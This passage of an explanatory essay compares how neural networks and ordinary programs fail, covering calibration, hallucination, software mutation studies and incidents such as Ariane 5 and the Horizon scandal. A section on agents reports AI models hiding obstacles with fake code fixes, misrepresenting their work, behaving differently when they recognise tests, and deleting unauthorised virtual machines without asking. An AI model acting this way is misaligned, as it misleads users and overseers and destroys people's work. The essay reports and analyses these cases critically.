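Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there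 on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so in almost every direction one class's lead keeps growing and its probability approaches 1.

Suppose the scores for "cat" and "dog" start equal, and "cat" gains 0.5 on "dog" with each unit of distance. The probability of "cat" is then 73 per cent at a distance of 2, 99.3 per cent at 10, and more than 99.99 per cent at 20, although the network has seen no training examples near that last point.

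Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, confidence on images therefore can't come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. A photograph of an unknown animal isn't far from the training data in this sense, because its pixels have ordinary values. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar, but it doesn't predict how confident they will be on any particular odd photograph.

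For images, Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to adversarial training. The training program searches near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, then adjusts the weights to lower that confidence. This greatly reduced confidence far from the training data, with little change in error on ordinary test images.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers group a network's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for an invented network that answered 1,000 questions.

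| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 |

The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points.

A low calibration error does not by itself make confidence scores useful. This network is right 73 per cent of the time. If it gave every answer with 73 per cent confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but a user could not tell from the scores which answers to check.

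*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that networks had become worse calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes, and linked the change to larger networks and newer training techniques. It also found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. This method divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax formula. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and "cat" leads by 4, the network's confidence in "cat" is 98 per cent. A temperature of 2 halves the lead and reduces the confidence to 88 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples left out of training.

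The 2017 result does not hold for all large networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions.

Distribution shift is a more persistent problem. The 2021 paper describes a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under shift. The decline was smaller in the newer networks, but a temperature fitted to familiar data still provides no information about unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues' networks for eye disease had the same problem with images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

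### Rejecting inputs and withholding answers

One remedy is to check whether an input is familiar before trusting the answer. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest detector uses the network's highest class probability as the score. Others measure the distance between the network's internal activations for the input and the nearest stored activations from the training examples. In 1987, Waltz credited associative memories with much the same ability.

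Researchers often score a detector by AUC, which in this setting is the probability that it rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Another common measure sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Suppose it accepts 20 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, and 100 of the next 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. The detector will catch 80 of those and reject 495 familiar inputs by mistake. Only about one alarm in seven will be real, so people may start to ignore the alarms.

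The result also depends on what the tester counts as unfamiliar. Handwritten digits are easy to separate from photographs of animals, but a new species of bird is much harder to separate from the species in the training data. A high score on the digits is therefore weak evidence that the system would detect the new bird.

A system can also abstain, which means withholding any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Testers then report the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers. If the network in the table gives only the answers in which it has 95 per cent confidence, it answers half the questions, and its error rate falls from 27 to 20 per cent. That removes 170 of its 270 errors, but also 330 right answers. If the stated confidence were accurate, the remaining 500 answers would contain 25 errors, but they contain 100.

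An ensemble instead uses disagreement between networks as a warning. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If three of five networks say "cat" with 99 per cent confidence and two say "dog" with 99 per cent, the average for "cat" is about 60 per cent, a much better warning than any single network gives. In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles did best on most measures, including under distribution shift. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

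Ensembles can't reveal an error that all their members share. If every network has learned to rely on a surgeon's ink marks, they will all agree when the ink is misleading. A confidence threshold also offers little protection from an attacker, since a network can be highly confident in its answers to adversarial examples.

### Why language models guess

A language model can signal failure by writing "I don't know", but models often write a plausible falsehood instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

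Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that this leads to false statements even if the text contains none. They imagined a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and used the language model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If *V* is the number of possible valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors, then

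error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *δ* is a measure of miscalibration that training tends to keep small. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny too. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort the ones it has never seen, and by this inequality it will also write wrong ones.

The number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough estimate of how many never appear. If 20 per cent appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after training on that text.

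This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would imitate the training text badly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can agree with every computable standard of truth on every input. But the proof gives no error rate, and hand-coded programs face similar limits.

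In the second stage of training, developers could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the rest blank and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the remaining 30 right and 24 wrong, and ranks higher with 76. If the test deducted a point for each error, the model that guessed would score 52 and the other would still score 70.

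"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how existing tests are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. The deduction is 9 points if *t* is 90 per cent.

OpenAI published a real example with the paper, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

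| Results on SimpleQA, 2025 | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Overall, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. Abstaining made its answers much more reliable, although more than half were still wrong.

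In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, so it was much harder than ordinary use and can't show how often users now get false answers.

Like grading, human ratings during training give models an incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites contrary evidence from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers.

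Both findings can be true because a model's probabilities may contain information about its errors that its written answer leaves out. Asking the same question several times can recover some of that information. The three different birthdays DeepSeek gave are good evidence that it was guessing, but this check would not catch a model that gave the same wrong date every time.

### Obstacles missing from the report

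A language model working as an agent also has to report on what it did. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) summarised a test by Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs. Twiss gave nine ChatGPT and Claude models a Python program that referred to a data column that did not exist, so no change to the code could supply the missing data. GPT-4 handled the problem well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, but GPT-5 produced a plausible, incorrect fix every time.

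A fix like that hides the failure. The original program stopped with an error identifying the missing column, while the altered one runs and returns wrong numbers. Twiss had asked for code without commentary, which made a written warning less likely. A single task is also weak evidence about how models compare in general, and all of these models are now old.

OpenAI ran a similar test on newer models for the GPT-6 Astra system card. It gave each model a task that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message mentioned this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this information ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks selected to elicit false reports, such as claims to have checked something, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. These ratios show a large improvement but not how common the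 problem remains, since a tenfold difference could mean 50 per cent against 5 or 1 per cent against 0.1.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

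OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls a model's failure to report obstacles "blocker deception". The name suggests an intention to mislead, but an omission alone doesn't establish one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was more worried by the scores that had stayed the same. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If models report obstacles more carefully in tests than in ordinary work, the tests underestimate how often they omit them.

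When an ordinary program tries to open a missing file, the operating system returns an error and the program raises an exception. Unless someone has written code to handle the exception, the program stops and prints the file's name, so a programmer has to do extra work to hide the problem. An agent usually receives the same error message, because its tools are ordinary programs. But the message becomes one more piece of text for the model to take into account, and the user may never see it.

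The agent may also look for another way to finish the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A simple delete command would have reported that the names did not exist and left the other machines alone.

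### Doubt in words

Error messages are less useful for problems that no programmer foresaw, and language models have an advantage there. A model can flag a request that makes no sense, identify which part of an answer is uncertain, and suggest how to check it, even if nobody wrote a test for that situation. Some hand-coded programs also report degrees of certainty, but only about conclusions that their rules can express. MYCIN, for example, could report how certain it was that a patient had a particular infection, but it could not warn that the patient might die before the drug took effect.

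Written doubt has to pass the same test as numerical confidence: statements that a model calls "certain" should be right more often than those it calls "probably true". Otherwise the words give the reader no information about which statements to trust. Written doubt is also harder for other software to act on than an exception. A payment system can automatically cancel a transaction when it receives an exception, but a cautious sentence in a report helps only if someone reads it.

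Engineers can combine the two kinds of warning. The harness around an agent is ordinary code, and it already handles the result of every operation the agent attempts. It can list the failed operations for the user, whatever the model writes in its summary.

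## Learned and hand-coded systems under comparable stress

Researchers have damaged, corrupted and attacked neural networks in many experiments, but they have seldom done the same to hand-coded programs, and hardly ever in the same experiment. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had both a network and a rule-based speech synthesiser, but damaged only the network. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) remarked in *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms* that work on symbolic systems seldom considered the failure of components. Most of the evidence therefore comes either from comparing networks with other learned systems that store their knowledge more explicitly, or from stressing ordinary programs on their own.

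### Decision trees and networks

Shavlik and colleagues compared networks trained by backpropagation with ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature at a time, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a label. Each path through the tree is a rule whose conditions must all hold. ID3 learns these rules from examples, so nobody writes them by hand. The study therefore tests whether the form of the stored knowledge matters, not whether it matters if a person or an algorithm produced it.

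The researchers used five data sets on soybean diseases, chess endgames, hearing disorders, heart disease and English pronunciation. Before they added any errors, the networks averaged 82.2 per cent accuracy on new examples and the trees 78.5 per cent. The networks took about 150 times as long to train.

To add noise, the researchers replaced feature values at random with other legal values and changed the labels of training examples at the same rate. The networks then did better on soybeans and chess, the trees did better on hearing disorders, and the performance of both fell at about the same rate on the other two data sets. The networks had a clearer advantage when values were missing. When the researchers removed whole features from every example, the performance of both methods again fell at about the same rate, and losing half the features often made little difference.

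Shavlik and colleagues attributed the networks' advantage to the way they combine evidence. A network weighs all the features at once, while a tree tests them one at a time, so a wrong value near the top can send a case down the wrong branch. Suppose each of five features is enough to tell two classes apart, and noise then flips each feature 10 per cent of the time. A tree built from clean data needs to test only one feature, so it will be right 90 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of all five will be right 99 per cent of the time. A tree built from noisy data can learn to test more than one feature, which may be why the measured differences were modest.

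Decision trees can also use partial evidence. When a value was missing, the researchers' version of ID3 usually followed every branch and combined their answers, weighted by probability. This worked better than the simpler methods they tried, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of missing values, and it was too slow for the pronunciation data.

In these tests, the training examples had the same kind and rate of errors as the test examples, so both methods could adjust to the errors in advance. A finished system exposed to noise for the first time might do much worse, but the study does not measure that.

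Contrary to the promise of the 1980s, a distributed code made learning from noisy data less dependable in the pronunciation task. The code represented each sound as a pattern over 26 outputs instead of giving each sound its own output. It raised the network's accuracy on clean data from 63 to 72 per cent. But with 10 per cent noise and a smaller training set, three runs that differed only in their random starting weights scored from 27 to 44 per cent. With 25 per cent noise, they scored from 0.1 to 19 per cent. Networks with one output per sound varied only a little. The distributed code was less dependable apparently because training got stuck in poor solutions.

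A later comparison on twelve datasets, *An experimental comparison of symbolic and neural learning algorithms* (1998), also found similar overall accuracy and described networks as quite robust to noisy and missing data. The advantage seems real but small, and it depends on the problem. Shavlik and colleagues describe a test on DNA sequences in which networks scored 92 per cent and ID3 82 per cent. They suspected that the task partly involved counting whether enough conditions held, which is awkward to express as a decision tree, although a programmer who knew this could write the rule in one line.

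### Phrase tables and neural translation

Translation is a harsher test, because engineers can train a system on one kind of text and then give it another. Koehn and Knowles (2017) did this with two kinds of system in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. A phrase-based system stores a large table of phrases and their possible translations, and builds its output from those entries. A neural system computes its output one word or word fragment at a time. Both learned from the same pairs of German and English sentences, so again neither was hand-coded.

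The researchers trained a separate system of each kind on each of five types of text: legal, medical and software texts, translations of the Koran, and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five types. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives each system's score on the type of text it was trained on and its average score on the other four.

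| Training text | Neural, familiar text | Neural, unfamiliar text | Phrase-based, familiar text | Phrase-based, unfamiliar text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Law | 31.1 | 4.9 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Medicine | 39.4 | 2.0 | 43.5 | 6.6 |
| Software | 42.1 | 3.5 | 39.8 | 3.8 |
| Koran | 15.9 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 2.9 |
| Subtitles | 25.9 | 8.6 | 22.1 | 12.4 |

The neural and phrase-based systems scored nearly the same on familiar text. On unfamiliar text, the neural system scored lower in 17 of the 20 combinations, but neither kind degraded gracefully. The neural systems' average score fell by about 87 per cent and the phrase-based systems' by about 78 per cent, and most of the resulting translations would have been of little use. Koehn and Knowles had deliberately chosen very different kinds of text.

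The bigger difference was that the neural systems tended to fail by producing plausible English unrelated to the original, while the phrase-based systems tended to produce visibly broken text. For the German sentence "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around". The neural system trained on software texts produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". But the neural system trained on law produced the nonsense "Sughum gravecorn", and the phrase-based system trained on the Koran produced a fluent mistranslation, "And you see".

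The same contrast appeared in familiar kinds of text. Koehn and Knowles compared how two systems with equal BLEU scores on news translated words that had never occurred in the training data. The neural system translated 60.1 per cent of them correctly and the phrase-based system 53.2 per cent, but some of the neural system's errors were much harder to see. One of the words was a verb meaning that the police had closed in on someone. The phrase-based system had no entry for it and left it in German, while the neural system wrote that the police had "stabbed" him. The neural system also left out more words altogether, 3,769 of the 64,379 examined against 2,274, and a reader who knows no German cannot notice an omission.

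Which design is more brittle also depends on the amount of training data. In a separate test on English and Spanish, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4 when trained on less than 400,000 words. With all 386 million words, the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4.

Training on all five kinds of text together removed almost all of the loss. The neural system then averaged 31.0 across them, about the same as the five specialised systems on their own subjects. Broader training data is also the main change in later translation systems. Engineers replaced the recurrent networks of 2017 with transformers trained on far more varied text, and many people now translate with general language models trained on law, medicine, software and scripture. Fewer kinds of text are new to these systems, so the 2017 scores don't indicate how accurate they are. Broader data doesn't by itself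 make their failures easier to see.

### Random edits to ordinary programs

The comparison also depends on the belief that ordinary software is brittle. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that in software the change of a single bit "can have the most drastic consequences", a remark that Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) quote in *Correctness Attraction*. Lanier's complaint that software breaks before it bends rests on the same idea. A small change certainly can have such consequences, and experimenters have determined whether most do by making small changes to software.

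In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs, including web servers, compression tools and four short sorting programs. Each edit deleted, copied or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code. They edited only code that the program's tests ran, since a change to unused code would do no harm. They then measured the share of edited programs that still compiled and passed every test.

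Schulte and colleagues found that, on average, 36.8 per cent of a program's edited versions still passed its tests, and no program scored below 21.2 per cent. The sorting programs had tests that covered every statement, and 26.7 per cent of their edited versions passed. The larger programs, whose tests covered much less of the code, averaged 43.7 per cent. Weak tests may explain some of that difference, but not the quarter of edits that survived thorough tests. The researchers also examined 35 surviving versions of one sorting program, bubble sort, by hand, and every one was a valid way to sort.

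They used a deliberately bad test that checked only whether the edited bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing. Of the edited versions, 84.8 per cent passed, but only about 27 per cent sorted correctly. Well over half therefore ran to the end and gave the wrong answer, and these silent failures made up roughly four fifths of all failures.

Langdon and Petke (2017), in *Software is Not Fragile*, tried every simple change to the executed code of several programs in C and related languages. Up to 89 per cent of the changed programs that compiled ran without error. This figure is a maximum rather than an average, and it excludes the most obvious failures, the changes that the compiler rejected.

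These experiments made one edit at a time, and a program that tolerates one edit may not tolerate many. If each edit had an independent 36.8 per cent chance of being harmless, fewer than one program in a hundred would survive five edits, and about one in 22,000 would survive ten. Schulte and colleagues did produce working versions of a sorting program 250 edits away from the original, but only by testing after each edit and discarding the versions that failed. By contrast, AlexNet kept most of its accuracy after losing half the connections into one of its later layers. The two kinds of damage aren't equal, because a statement contributes more to a program than a connection does to a network, but these results don't suggest that a program could lose half its statements and keep working.

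### One wrong value

Danglot and colleagues took ten short Java programs and, without altering the code, changed one value once during each run. In most runs they added 1 to a whole number. In the rest they changed a "true" to a "false" or the reverse. They did this at every possible moment for a fixed set of inputs, a total of 2.9 million runs, and checked each output against a complete standard of correctness. About 68 per cent of the outputs were correct.

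Individual programs differed widely from the average. After a change to a whole number, a program that finds edges in images gave the correct output 94 per cent of the time, and one that computes MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, only 29 per cent. Reversing a true-or-false value did more harm, because it usually changes which instructions the program carries out next. After such a reversal, the compression, fingerprint and line-fitting programs gave the correct output less than 1 per cent of the time.

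The damage also varied widely within a single program. The researchers tested 41 places in quicksort, a standard sorting program. Adding 1 never did harm at 19 of them and always ruined the result at three. Those three places resemble a language model's super weight, except that a programmer can find them by reading the code.

Of the runs in which adding 1 spoiled quicksort's result, fewer than 2 per cent raised an exception. The rest finished normally and returned a wrong answer. The program had no final check that the list was in order, although such a check takes only a few lines of code. There is no equally simple way to check whether an image classifier is right that a picture shows a dog.

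### Where the errors go

A network tolerates scattered faults by averaging over many units. The programs in these experiments have no such redundancy, so their tolerance needs another explanation. Danglot and colleagues looked for one by studying the most tolerant places in each program.

Often a later step removes the error. To divide a message into blocks, the fingerprint program adds 8 to the message's length, divides by 64 and rounds down. Every total from 64 to 127 gives the same result, so an extra 1 nearly always makes no difference. The edge detector averages the brightness of neighbouring points, which removes a small error in one of them. Comparisons have the same effect, since 15 and 16 are both greater than 10. In other cases the program overwrites the wrong value before anything reads it.

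Some programs correct errors as they run. A root-finding program keeps improving its estimate until it is good enough, so a disturbance along the way usually only adds some steps. A disturbance can also be harmless where a program would work with any of several values. Quicksort, for example, chooses one item and divides the rest into larger and smaller ones, and it sorts correctly whichever item it chooses.

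Extra space can also make a program more tolerant of errors. In a program that compares genetic sequences, making a table one row too large never affected the answer, but making it one row too small always did. The experimenters mostly added 1, so they may have chosen the less harmful change in places like this, although subtracting 1 gave quicksort almost the same overall score.

*Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) gives a more general account. Most operations in a program lose information, because different inputs can lead to the same output. An error deep inside a calculation has to pass through many such operations to reach the output. If each operation let through half of the errors that reached it, ten in a row would let through about one in a thousand. An error close to the output passes through fewer operations, so it is more likely to survive. AlexNet showed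 roughly the opposite pattern, since damage to the first layer, the furthest from the output, did the most harm.

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* that a test can miss a fault either because the wrong value is gone before the check runs or because the check cannot detect it. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, tracked more than 43,000 small code changes through 1.1 million test runs. Once a change had corrupted a program's internal state, the corruption frequently lasted to the end of the run, and the test did not always detect it. A significant share of the seemingly harmless changes had left traces that a better test would have caught.

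This weakens Schulte and colleagues' figures for large programs with limited tests more than those of Danglot and colleagues, who checked the whole output. But Danglot and colleagues' inputs were limited in a similar way. One loop in the fingerprint program looked tolerant because the test messages were only 100 characters long, and the same disturbance broke the result for a message of 10,000 characters. They accept that their percentages may be too high.

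All of these experiments concern damage, so they give no reason to expect that a program will cope with a misspelled name or an unfamiliar disease. The same loss of information that hides a harmless error from the user can just as easily hide a serious one from the tester.

### Running through errors

Some of the brittleness of ordinary software is deliberate. Gray advised programmers to make a module stop as soon as it detects a fault. In 2004, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues tried the opposite in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. They targeted memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Their compiler, which turns source code into a working program, added instructions to discard every invalid write and make up a value for every invalid read, so the program kept running.

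They tested five widely used programs with known memory errors: the web server Apache, the mail system Sendmail, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and the file manager Midnight Commander. They compiled three versions of each. The standard version let the invalid write happen, the second stopped with an error message at the first memory error, and the failure-oblivious version kept running after memory errors.

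Pine shows the difference most clearly. A message with an unusual sender field crashed the standard version and made the checking version stop, both before the user could read any mail. Restarting did not help, because the message was still in the mailbox. The failure-oblivious version cut the sender field short in the message list, which had no room for all of it anyway, and displayed it in full when the user opened the message.

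Sendmail made a memory error every time it checked for new mail, so the version that stopped at errors could not run at all. The failure-oblivious version delivered hundreds of thousands of messages correctly, even while the researchers repeatedly attacked it. Apache could already replace crashed processes, but this took time. Under a stream of attacks, the failure-oblivious version served 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the version that stopped at errors.

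All three versions used the same hand-written instructions for handling mail and web pages. They differed only in how they responded to an invalid operation, and that was enough to turn a total failure into a loss that most users would never notice. Explicit rules therefore do not force a program to fail abruptly.

Rinard and colleagues attributed the success to what they called short error propagation distances. A server handles each request almost independently, so an error in one seldom affects another. They expected the method to suit numerical programs less well, because a single made-up value can spread through the whole calculation. They also chose programs with a particular kind of fault, so the result doesn't show how often the method would work elsewhere.

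The method tolerates memory errors without warning the user that they occurred. Mutt shortened an over-long folder name and requested a folder that did not exist, and the mail server's reply led to an ordinary error message. If the shortened name had belonged to another folder, Mutt would have opened the wrong one without warning the user. The compiler could keep a log of memory errors, but Rinard and colleagues acknowledged that making errors less harmful also gives people less reason to fix them. The gang memory of McClelland and colleagues also tolerated errors without giving any sign of them.

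### When the problem changes

A sorting program that survives a random edit still cannot sort by a new criterion until someone rewrites part of it. Sussman (2007) addresses this kind of brittleness in *Building Robust Systems*, defining a robust system as one that behaves acceptably in a wider range of situations than its designers anticipated. He argues that programmers design software too tightly for one job, so that a small change to the problem can require a large change to the program, and people eventually have to replace it entirely.

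Sussman contrasted this with living things, which often have several quite different ways to meet the same need. The body can get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, so if one source fails, the others remain. Engineers sometimes duplicate a critical part, but Sussman thought they almost never deliberately provide a second, different method.

The mutation experiments show that many slightly altered versions of a program still work, and Schulte and colleagues used such variants to get around bugs. They planted a bug in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program without using any test that revealed the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to avoid it. Ordinary software therefore has some of the diversity that Sussman wanted, although nobody put it there deliberately, a finished program makes no use of it, and none of the variants could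 do a new job.

Sussman's evidence is thin. He offered the text editor Emacs and the Internet as engineered systems that had adapted well, and drew most of his other evidence from biology. *Software Design for Flexibility* (2022), a review of a later book with the same title that Sussman co-wrote, criticizes the book for asserting its case without a compelling argument, never properly defining a "truly robust system" and giving Emacs as its only software example. The complaint about definitions applies less to the 2007 essay, which does include a definition. But neither that definition nor the essay's examples show how often small changes in a problem lead to large changes in code.

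Even if Sussman is right, his argument doesn't favour neural networks. He blamed common programming practice, and some of the remedies he recommended came from symbolic AI. A trained network also does one job, and engineers have to retrain it when the job changes. This can take little work, as it did when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with a few extra examples. General language models often don't need retraining, because a user can give them a new task just by describing it. A fair test would change a task by a measured amount and compare the work needed to adapt a program and a network, but none of these studies did that.

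### The four stresses side by side

The table lists what experimenters have found for each kind of stress. "Untested" marks combinations that none of these experiments covered. A single example, such as MYCIN's advice on cholera, does not count as a test because it shows that a failure can happen but not how performance changes as stress grows.

| Stress | Neural networks | Hand-coded programs | Both in the same experiment |
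|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the system | Usually a gradual loss from many small, scattered faults; sudden failure if a critical weight or bit changes | Often no effect from a single random change; many harmful changes give wrong output without a crash; heavy damage untested | Untested |
| Random noise and gaps in the input | Often a gradual loss on average, with abrupt failures in individual cases | Untested | Untested; networks did slightly better than learned decision trees |
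| Unfamiliar conditions | Losses from slight to almost total, often with no warning | Untested | Untested; neural translation lost more than learned phrase-based translation, and more of its errors were fluent |
| Inputs chosen to cause errors | Near-total failure after tiny changes in ordinary image classifiers; partial resistance after adversarial training | Crashes or corrupted memory in five programs with known faults; all five kept working when the compiler discarded invalid writes | Untested |

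## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Experimenters have rarely exposed hand-coded programs to unfamiliar conditions, but ordinary use does so all the time. When a failure is serious enough, investigators record what triggered it, how much harm it did, and how long people took to notice it and then to repair it. These records cover both hand-coded and learned systems, but they can't replace a controlled comparison, because the worst failures attract the most investigation and may not be typical.

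### A rocket and 8.5 million computers

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 36 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's movement and orientation. The program tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767, so the conversion raised an exception. The programmers had protected similar conversions in the same part of the code, but not this one.

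The code that failed on Ariane 5 came from Ariane 4, where its measure of horizontal speed had always stayed within range. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the value went out of range. In a neural network, this kind of change in the inputs would be called a distribution shift.

The rocket carried two of these units, but both ran the same software, and the backup had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. A spare protects against independent faults but not against a bug that both units share. Gray's method of retrying the operation would not have helped either, because the number would still have been too large.

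Each unit stopped when it detected the error, in keeping with fail-fast design. However, the main computer did not recognize the failure, so it interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and steered by it. The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data instead of stopping.

On 19 July 2024, the computer-security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Falcon software. Windows computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

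The Hacker News (2024) attributes the crash to a miscount in which one component expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20. When an update referred to the twenty-first input, the program read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The mismatch had been in the software since February, but earlier updates accepted any value for that input, so the program had never tried to read it. A fault can therefore go unnoticed for months and then crash millions of machines within an hour.

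CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had crashed before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online by 29 July, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Its engineers added the missing check on the length of the list on 25 July, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) gave 9 August as the expected date of its general release.

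### Errors that looked like theft

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a program of this kind records a £1,000 delivery of cash twice, the branch will appear to be £1,000 short. The program keeps running and shows normal-looking figures, the same ones it would show if somebody had taken the money.

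The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract. It made some of them repay the supposed losses and prosecuted others. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, which was hard for subpostmasters to do. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025) reports the public inquiry's finding that at least 13 suicides may be linked to the scandal.

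Subpostmasters saw the shortfalls and complained about them, but the cause was hidden. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, found that a number of senior people knew Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). The High Court ruled in 2019, about two decades after Horizon was introduced, that its bugs could cause shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some victims died before they received compensation.

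Because Horizon's code was readable, engineers could in principle have traced each of its accounting errors to particular instructions, as they did with Ariane 5. But someone with access to the code had to suspect it first. The Ariane 5 explosion made it obvious that something was wrong, whereas the Post Office blamed subpostmasters for the missing money.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

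Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, the software company Epic released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The Epic Sepsis Model is a learned system but not a neural network. Its original version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability.

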